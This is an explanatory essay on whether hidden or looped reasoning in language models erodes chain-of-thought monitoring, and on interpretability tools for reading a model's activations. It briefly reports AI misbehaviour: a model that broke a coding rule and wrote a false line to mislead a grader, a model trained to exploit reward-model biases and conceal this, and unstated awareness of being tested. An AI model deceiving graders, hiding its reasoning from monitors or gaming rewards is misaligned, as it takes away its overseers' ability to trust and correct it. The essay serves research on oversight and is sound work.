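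AlphaZero also began without language, so it had none to drift away from. Its training shows what reward can produce from random parameters. A latent reasoner usually begins with human concepts, and AlphaZero's results don't show whether it would keep them through further training.

Finally, AlphaZero doesn't reason through a long chain of hidden vectors. The gradient passes through its 20 blocks once for each position. Between passes, the search moves from one chess position to another, and a person can set up each of these positions on a board. In this respect AlphaZero resembles a model that reasons in words more than it resembles Coconut. Its unfamiliar concepts developed within single passes, and critics of the original argument think the same could happen in any reasoning model now in use.

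## How far the argument applies to current models

Today's language models are much deeper than AlphaZero's network of 20 blocks. Their room for unfamiliar concepts depends partly on their opaque serial depth, the number of operations they perform between one written word and the next.

### Counting the operations

The definition in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* comes from the theory of circuits. It represents a model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path. Opaque serial depth counts only paths that don't pass through readable text, and it uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. (Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would make any model look shallow.) Nobody can find the shallowest circuit in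 practice, so the published figures are upper bounds.

Operations that run side by side don't add depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues arrive at

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

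Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers each hidden vector contains) and S is the context length in tokens. In each layer, the longest path includes four matrix multiplications, three that sum over d numbers and one that sums over 4d. Attention adds a sum over up to S tokens. The 17 consists of 7 for comparing 128-number pieces of vectors, 2 for summing over 4d instead of d, and 8 for various small steps.

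In a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 64 × 86 = 5,504. A longer chain of thought doesn't add to this depth, and neither do written summaries or written messages between agents.

The total depends on the counting rules. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the Google DeepMind researchers who introduced the measure got 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 because they allow each operation to do more. Totals are comparable only if they were counted under the same rules.

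The table applies the rules from Sheffield and colleagues to the 64-layer example.

| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought of any length | 5,504 |
| All layers looped twice per token | 11,008 |
| All layers looped 32 times per token | 176,128 |
| Text diffusion, 48 rounds, only words carried over | 5,504 |
| Text diffusion, 48 rounds, hidden vectors carried over too | 264,192 |
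| 128 invented tokens | 704,512 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 5,504,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has also grown slowly in open models, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so a model needs 16 times as many to become twice as deep. If the computing power that companies use for training keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. Looping every layer twice would double depth immediately.

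Recurrent designs differ in how much depth they add. A classic recurrent network updates a hidden state at every token, so its longest hidden path grows with the length of the text. Mamba is also recurrent, but its updates are simple enough that a computer can combine many of them in parallel and get the same result, so it is only moderately deeper than a transformer. The same is true of the DeltaNet layers in Kimi-K3, a recent open model. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi-K3's extra depth somewhat concerning, but less than they would if it came from stacking more layers.

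### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought looped models to wide attention. It reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's forthcoming model would also make less of the model's thinking visible. An anonymous source told the publication that the technique was recurrent depth. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far if the report was true.

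Pachocki replied within hours that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra used loops, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred to Pachocki's post. Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. According to Kahn, they said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details about the architecture later. He also expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture.

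His figure rules out hidden reasoning on the scale of a thousand continuous thoughts, but a model with more ordinary layers and no loops could also fit it. The figure compares Astra with GPT-4, a 2023 model whose architecture OpenAI has never published, rather than with Astra's immediate predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* offers a guess that Astra runs its loop three or four times.

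Greenblatt asked how easily OpenAI could add more loops, whether Astra could already reason unusually well without writing, and whether the design would make it natural to build much deeper models in future. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki, like Greenblatt, co-wrote the 2025 joint paper, which asked developers to report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning.

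### What OpenAI and its testers found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) bears on Greenblatt's question about reasoning without writing. When OpenAI turned off Astra's chain of thought, the model could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to write the working elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute tested this with mathematics competition problems. It estimated that, in a single pass, Astra could solve problems that take a person 30.9 minutes half the time. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in the model's training data.

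Greater depth could explain part of this jump. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an earlier study that its author worked on, which suggested that a model reasoning without a chain of thought needs about 1.3 times as many layers for this time to double. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes 3.1 doublings, which would require about 2.3 times as many layers (1.3^3.1). That falls within the two- to threefold increase that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But the author isn't very confident in the 1.3 figure, and expects an extra loop to help less than extra layers would. A model can also improve at this for reasons other than depth.

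OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought contained less of the information a monitor needs than Sol's did. Most of the difference came from shorter chains, some of which were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote longer chains, the gap mostly closed, though in a few tests Astra remained harder to monitor at any length. The UK AI Security Institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases, some of which it expected to make sense in context. These changes look more like new notation than new concepts, but the institute tested whether the reasoning was legible and did not test what the phrases stood for inside the model.

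OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over how it writes its chain of thought. This doesn't establish why Astra reasons so much better without writing, though the two abilities rose together. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause of the lower monitorability is unclear, but that greater depth could have contributed substantially.

OpenAI's November study, which Pachocki co-wrote, found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. The researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This supports both sides of the September dispute, since architecture can matter but the trend does not depend on it alone. The study does not show how much of Astra's improvement came from loops.

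### Whether more loops pay off

Several other developers have released looped models, most of them small. ByteDance's Ouro runs its layers four times, and Nanbeige4.2-3B runs them twice. Loopie also runs its layers twice, and uses about 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues trained with an average of 32 rounds, is still the deepest of the larger experiments. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* recalled speculation from the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was looped too, but didn't know whether anyone had confirmed or refuted it.

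A looped model that runs 22 layers twice uses about as much computation as a model that runs 44 different layers once, and has to store as many intermediate results. It mainly saves memory for the parameters. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, but *SMELT* (2026) found a much smaller advantage in a more careful comparison. It compared looped and ordinary models with the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for past tokens. The looped models, which ran the middle half of their layers twice, needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text equally well.

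That is a good reason to loop twice, but not necessarily a hundred times. Nanbeige's developers tried a third loop and found that it added little and made training slower and less stable. Huginn stopped improving on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after about eight loops, although further loops improved its results in mathematics and programming.

The research survey in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* supports the same conclusion, but an AI model wrote the survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. According to the survey, one group found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth. If so, going from 16 rounds to 32 improves accuracy only as much as going from one to two, but takes 16 times as many extra rounds. Another group's ordinary looped models got worse between three and six rounds and collapsed at nine,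 while a more stable version could train with up to 12.

These results make a quick move to hundreds of loops less likely. But the experiments used models much smaller than Astra, and most measured the benefits of pretraining. The post's author has argued that recurrent designs become more practical as companies use a larger share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. If that is right, large loop counts would become more useful in reinforcement learning, which is the training that the argument about concepts concerns. Nobody has published a test of this at the scale of a leading model.

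### What a few loops would do to a model's concepts

When reinforcement learning rewards a token from a looped model, the gradient goes back through every loop that produced it. Training can therefore adjust a longer stretch of hidden computation, much as it could with more layers. In the 64-layer example, two loops would extend that stretch from 5,504 operations to 11,008. A model could use the extra operations to build a concept that takes more steps to compute, but it would still have to output a token at the end.

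Each written token separates one pass through the loops from the next. The hidden vectors of earlier tokens remain available through attention, but each round of the loop can normally use only what the same round computed for those tokens. A result from the last round therefore can't reach the first round at the next token unless the model writes it out. No hidden path is longer than one full set of loops, however many tokens the model writes.

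To save memory, Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version of the looped design that removes this separation by letting all the rounds share a single store of past results. The first round at a new token could then use what the last round had computed at earlier tokens, and Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Two rounds with a shared store could therefore allow a longer hidden chain of reasoning than 32 rounds with separate stores. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the store between their two rounds, but the model performed worse. If Pachocki counts depth as Sheffield and colleagues do, his figure implies that Astra doesn't share a store between rounds.

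Continuous thought removes the separation, because the final hidden vector becomes the next input. A concept with no name could pass through a thousand steps, and the gradient could in principle adjust all of them together, although it tends to vanish or explode over that many steps. The argument that hidden-state training leads to less human concepts applies most directly to this kind of model. It applies to a model with a few loops and separate stores about as much as it does to an ordinary model with more layers.

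Loops might even restrict a model's concepts more than extra layers do. A 32-layer model looped twice has only half as many distinct layers as a 64-layer model, and each layer has to work on vectors from both rounds. For this reason, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) found that looping hardly changes how much information a model can memorise but improves its reasoning on multi-step mathematics problems. This suggests that loops give a model more computation for using what it knows, but little more space to store new information. However, a new concept may need little storage, and the study did not examine concepts.

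### Why depth doesn't measure strangeness

A concept can be very strange without requiring many sequential steps to compute. People may be unable to understand a category that depends on a weighted sum of ten thousand measurements, but a circuit can add the terms in parallel in about 14 rounds, roughly a sixth of one layer in the 64-layer example. Conversely, a model could spend a thousand continuous thoughts on long division using only ideas that a schoolchild knows.

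Some depth has nothing to do with concepts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeatedly rescales small sets of 16 numbers to keep them in balance. Sheffield and colleagues count about 100 operations each time, and the model does this twice in each of its 61 layers, for a total of about 12,200. The rescaling uses no learned parameters, so training can't teach it a new concept, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high total as a flaw in their measure.

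Depth also can't show what ordinary reinforcement learning has changed, because a company can calculate depth before training starts. Astra's depth would stay the same even if its concepts moved away from human ones during that training.

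## What unfamiliar concepts would mean for reading a model's internals

We have to examine a model's activations to find out whether training has moved its concepts away from human ones. Most tools for this start from concepts people already have, which is why the original argument ends with the prediction that a model with less human concepts would be harder to interpret. How much harder it would be depends on which tool we use.

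Cantor's discovery that some infinities are uncountable provides a test case. Suppose a mathematician in 1860, before that discovery, had a modern language model trained only on text from before that date, and every tool researchers use today to study models. Suppose also that reinforcement learning had led the model to distinguish countable infinities, such as the whole numbers, which can be put in a list, from uncountable ones, such as the points on a line, which can't. The distinction would help the model prove theorems, but the mathematician would have no word for it and wouldn't suspect that it exists.

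### Looking for a concept one already has

The simplest tool is the probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers also used on AlphaZero. Its weights form a direction in the activations, and fitting them requires labelled examples, such as passages marked as French or not French. The mathematician could train an accurate probe for "infinite", but it would respond to both kinds of infinity, so she couldn't tell from its success that the model treats them differently.

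She could instead label the examples by what the model does. If it approaches two groups of theorems in puzzlingly different ways, she can train a probe to separate the groups, which gives her a direction in the activations before she knows what it represents. Schut and colleagues found their chess concepts similarly, by contrasting the plans AlphaZero chose with those it rejected. But this method only works if the concept changes the model's behaviour in a way that somebody notices.

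The logit lens needs no labels, but it needs a word that matches the concept. It always ranks some word first, even when none matches. In 1860 the top words might be "infinite", "line" and "continuous", which are related to the concept but don't express it. If no word stood out, that could be a sign that the concept has no matching word, but it could also mean that the lens works badly at that layer.

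Anthropic's J-lens improves the translation by fitting a linear map for each layer, based on how small changes in an activation affect later computation, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. This version is better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But a concept with no word for it is likely to give a poor readout, so discarding those clusters could remove the evidence of it.

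According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*'s May and June paper highlights, the J-lens revealed a small workspace of concepts that a model can put into words. The model uses these concepts for multi-step reasoning, while more automatic processing happens elsewhere. If most reasoning must pass through such a workspace, concepts without words may matter less than the original argument implies. But the J-lens outputs words, so it is poorly suited to finding reasoning that doesn't use words.

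Many human concepts have no single word either. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) handles these by building a direction from each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. If the candidates included "too many to list", that phrase would bring the mathematician close to Cantor's idea. But the method generates its candidates from the source text and a clue to the first token, so it would have to generate a phrase that nobody in 1860 had a reason to write about the points on a line.

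### Finding a feature first and naming it afterwards

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without relying on labels or words. They think a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and a single number in an activation means little by itself. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where each d is a direction and nearly all the weights f are zero. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the dictionary might contain 100,000 directions, with fifty in use at a time.

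If the model often uses the distinction between the two infinities, one of these directions may well correspond to it. Suppose it is feature 48,213. To name the feature, the mathematician reads the passages in which it is most active. They are about lines, curves and solid bodies, so she calls it "unbroken shapes". Her label does well on the usual check, which is whether it predicts where the feature will be active in other text.

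Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this check can't distinguish a label that describes what a feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. A label that does well on the check may therefore fail when the data change. The mathematician's label would fail on an uncountable set with no unbroken stretch, which Cantor described in 1883, so no text from 1860 could have exposed the mistake.

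Automation makes naming features faster but may not make unfamiliar concepts easier to name accurately. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to explain a feature from its direction, without example passages. A model that has learned to explain features in existing terms will presumably describe a new one that way too.

Experiments on the model are a better check. Šekrst and Geld describe one in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The mathematician could likewise suppress feature 48,213 and see which proofs go wrong. If they included proofs that had nothing to do with shapes, she would know that her label was wrong, even if she had no better one. But each prompt takes a lot of human work, and she would have to choose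 which of 100,000 features to doubt.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with English. Anthropic introduced them in May 2026 in a paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder of this kind has two modules, both made from the model under study:

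- The activation verbaliser is a full copy of the model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token's embedding in the prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all.
- The activation reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, without the original text, and produces a vector.

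Training tries to make the reconstructed vector ĥ match the original h, by minimising the average of |h − ĥ|². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and 1 is perfect. If guessing h̄ gave an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructions an error of 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

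The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser samples its words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. This is another case of reinforcement learning over written tokens, and the reward does not require English. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. However, those runs started from unmodified copies of the model, which wrote nonsense when given an activation even before this training.

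To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model must be "thinking" at the point where a passage stopped. This training brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the verbaliser's initial behaviour, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

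The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. In another experiment, the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

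The tool has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's descriptions included "Russian" long before the model wrote any. The researchers traced the problem to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They also used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts had such signs, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent.

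The most relevant result for unfamiliar concepts comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit a list of supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. AI agents that investigated the model with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of its behavior without access to its training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. English could express that idea without a dedicated feature because it can combine familiar words.

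The descriptions also contain many false claims. If a passage is about a dynasty, for instance, a description may name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing fell. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes. This advice wouldn't help the mathematician much, because the difference between the two infinities is a detail within a familiar theme.

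### When no word fits

Suppose the mathematician trains a natural language autoencoder on her model and applies it while the model is working on the points of a line. The verbaliser might write that the text concerns a proof about an infinite collection of points. The reconstructor consists of the model's own layers, so it may also be able to tell the two infinities apart. When it reads about points on a line, it could compute the distinction itself and include it in the reconstructed vector. The error would then be small even though the English would not mention the new concept.

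If the distinction couldn't be inferred from the context, the verbaliser would have to describe it or leave it out. Leaving it out would raise the error, but probably not noticeably. With 70 per cent of the variance explained, 30 per cent is already missing, so the loss of a concept responsible for half a per cent would be hard to detect. A poor score can also have causes other than an unfamiliar concept. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that when a tool fails to recover text from an activation, the information may still be there and the tool may be at fault.

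A good score can also be misleading. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, as a shelf mark identifies a library book. The description need not explain what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a released autoencoder by using its reconstructor to judge between descriptions. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a fluent description with one false claim in only 60.2 per cent of 35 comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. "Unbroken" and "too many to list" would also differ by a single claim. The test used only claims that anyone could check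 against the conversation, which should be the easy ones.

The two modules might also develop a private code for a concept that has no word. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the true content, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that jointly trained modules consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Full-sized autoencoders have shown little sign of this so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Denamganaï found the same when an unrelated model reworded them. These changes would break a code that depended on exact wording, but they might not break one that depended on meaning. For example, if "river" stood for some unnamed property of numbers, the French word for river might work just as well.

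A single number for reconstruction error is therefore a poor way to detect new concepts, but the pattern of the error might be more useful. Researchers could subtract each reconstruction from the original activation, look for directions that recur in the remainder, and suppress them in the model to see whether they matter.

Comparing a model before and after training is another way to narrow the search. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word, then had an autoencoder describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. Researchers could use the same method to isolate what reinforcement learning added to a model, but the secrets here were ordinary words rather than unfamiliar concepts. The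 study also covered only light retraining, and even then the autoencoder's reconstructions got noticeably worse for the largest model.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test that comes a little closer to an unnamed concept. It uses English essays by writers with nine native languages, and checks whether descriptions of an 8-billion-parameter model's activations reveal each writer's native language. The test is meant to cover knowledge the model can't or won't state when asked. The cues in the essays may be too subtle for most people to describe, but "native language" is a human category, and the researchers knew to look for it.

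### Giving the concept a new word

If no word exists for a model's concept, researchers can create one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for the concepts machines use, and they propose a way to train these words. The training changes only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

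Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed this further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. The new word's embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. Each training example has a request containing the new word, a response that fits the concept and one that doesn't. Gradient descent then adjusts the embedding until the model prefers the fitting responses. The method is based on an old idea from linguistics, that the contexts a word appears in determine its meaning.

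*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an experiment by the same group in which the training responses were all terse single sentences. When the researchers asked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, for synonyms of the new word, it produced "lack". They thought this was a failure until they asked the model for "a lack answer" on how to make tiramisu and got a recipe that consisted of little more than three ingredients and "Repeat." The word "lack" reproduced the terse tone better than "single-sentence" did, and it even worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

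The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It passes their test because it has much the same effect on the model as the new word, but it would tell a person almost nothing about the concept. The method can therefore produce descriptions that are correct for the model but useless to people. Longer descriptions may be better. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show a complete lack of understanding of the prompt, which anyone can follow.

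These were all concepts that people already had. To use the method on a new one, the mathematician could collect passages in which feature 48,213 is active and others in which it isn't. A word trained on these examples would let her ask the model which collections the concept applies to, and why, before she understood it. She might then learn the concept from the answers, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know when models can describe what they have learned. If a concept depended on ten thousand measurements, people might be able to get a word for it but not understand it.

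### Translating between two ontologies

The problem of connecting a model's concepts to human ones is older than these tools. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called it eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will record, and the owner wants to know whether a diamond is still there. A thief might fool the cameras by putting a picture of the diamond in front of them. The model's internal variables might encode this trick, but they need not include one for "diamond".

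To get an answer, developers could train a reporter, a component that turns the model's internal state into a yes-or-no answer. They can check its answers only in cases that people understand. A reporter that accurately translates the internal state would get all of those cases right, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two give different answers only when the cameras mislead people, which is when the owner most needs the truth. The more the model's concepts differ from human ones, the more complicated an accurate translation becomes, and training may then produce the reporter that predicts human beliefs because it is simpler.

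Natural language autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they learn from activations rather than people's answers. But the verbaliser starts by copying Claude's guesses, based only on the text, about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. Reinforcement learning then rewards information about the actual activation, which should make the verbaliser's translations more accurate, though nobody can check by how much. Denamganaï separates claims about the input text, claims about what the hidden state contains, and claims about the model's processing, such as what it intends. Oversight depends mostly on claims about processing, which people can't check against the conversation as they can claims about the input text.

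The work on test awareness shows how a mismatch between a model's concept and its English description could go unnoticed. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, or steered the model away from the idea of being tested, the descriptions mentioned tests less often or about equally often. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would have responded the same way. The model's concept could overlap with "this is a test" but differ from it in important cases, and the English description would be the same.

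But many questions about safety don't require a complete translation. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one anyway and added a line to the code saying it hadn't. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and to misleading it with that line, though the model's written output mentioned neither. Cheating is a familiar concept, and a model could use many mathematical concepts that nobody has named while still representing deception in a form that existing tools can find. New concepts would be most dangerous if they replaced the ones people want to monitor, such as harm or permission.

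### Strange concepts and long computations

Hidden reasoning can be hard to follow even if every concept in it is familiar. Suppose a model reasons through 1,000 continuous thoughts about ordinary prices and dates. A natural language autoencoder produces up to 500 tokens describing the activation at one layer and position, so describing each thought once could take 500,000 tokens. The descriptions would also not explain how one thought led to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of text.

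Errors also accumulate across readings. If each reading has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 readings are all right is about 0.6 per cent. Better tools would help reduce these errors, but a new vocabulary would not.

A strange concept makes a model hard to read in a different way from a long computation, and may do so within a single pass through the layers. Discovering the concept could take years, but most of that work is done only once, whereas a long computation has to be followed afresh for every new problem. Anyone who has learned Cantor's distinction between sizes of infinity can recognise it wherever it appears. But if a model keeps building new concepts out of its earlier ones, people might never catch up.

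Written reasoning helps people more with long computations than with unfamiliar concepts. It divides a computation into stages that people can check one at a time, but a model can still use a word in a sense its readers don't know. A company that gave up written reasoning would therefore certainly make long computations harder to check, whether or not reinforcement learning through hidden states also produces less human concepts.

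### Whether such tools could replace readable reasoning

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research responded to Google DeepMind's success in reading the hidden vectors of DiffusionGemma by saying that white-box interpretability is unlikely to substitute fully for a chain of thought. They predict that it will become less effective as models grow, but give no figures for the decline. One reason to expect a decline is that larger models can represent more, so a 500-token description may leave more out. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did explain less of the variance than those for the two smaller Claude models.

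Yet the same autoencoder did best on four of the five tests of how informative its descriptions were. Differences between the models make this comparison uncertain, but it fits the main counterargument, that the translator is a copy of the model and so improves with it. A more capable model should also be better at explaining an unfamiliar idea. A model can control what it writes in a chain of thought, whereas the verbaliser is rewarded for conveying what is in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbaliser may therefore report honestly even when the model would not.

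The weak point in this case is checking the translator's descriptions. A better translator can produce more convincing descriptions, but reconstruction is a poor test of whether they are right. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it.

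Readable reasoning is also an imperfect standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the industry body in January, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of defence and "not a silver bullet". Monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning. The forum expected it to remain useful in the near future because standard architectures can't reason at length without writing. But in December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

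Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities for a related reason. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes tools that read activations more urgent. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how a neural network works, but that has proved difficult, so it now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

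Lindsey worries about how much thinking goes unwritten, not how strange it is. The new priorities suit that worry but may suit the problem of unfamiliar concepts less well. A full account of a network would have included its unnamed concepts, but a monitor for deception starts from a human concept and would detect an unfamiliar one only if it happened to be involved in deceiving someone.
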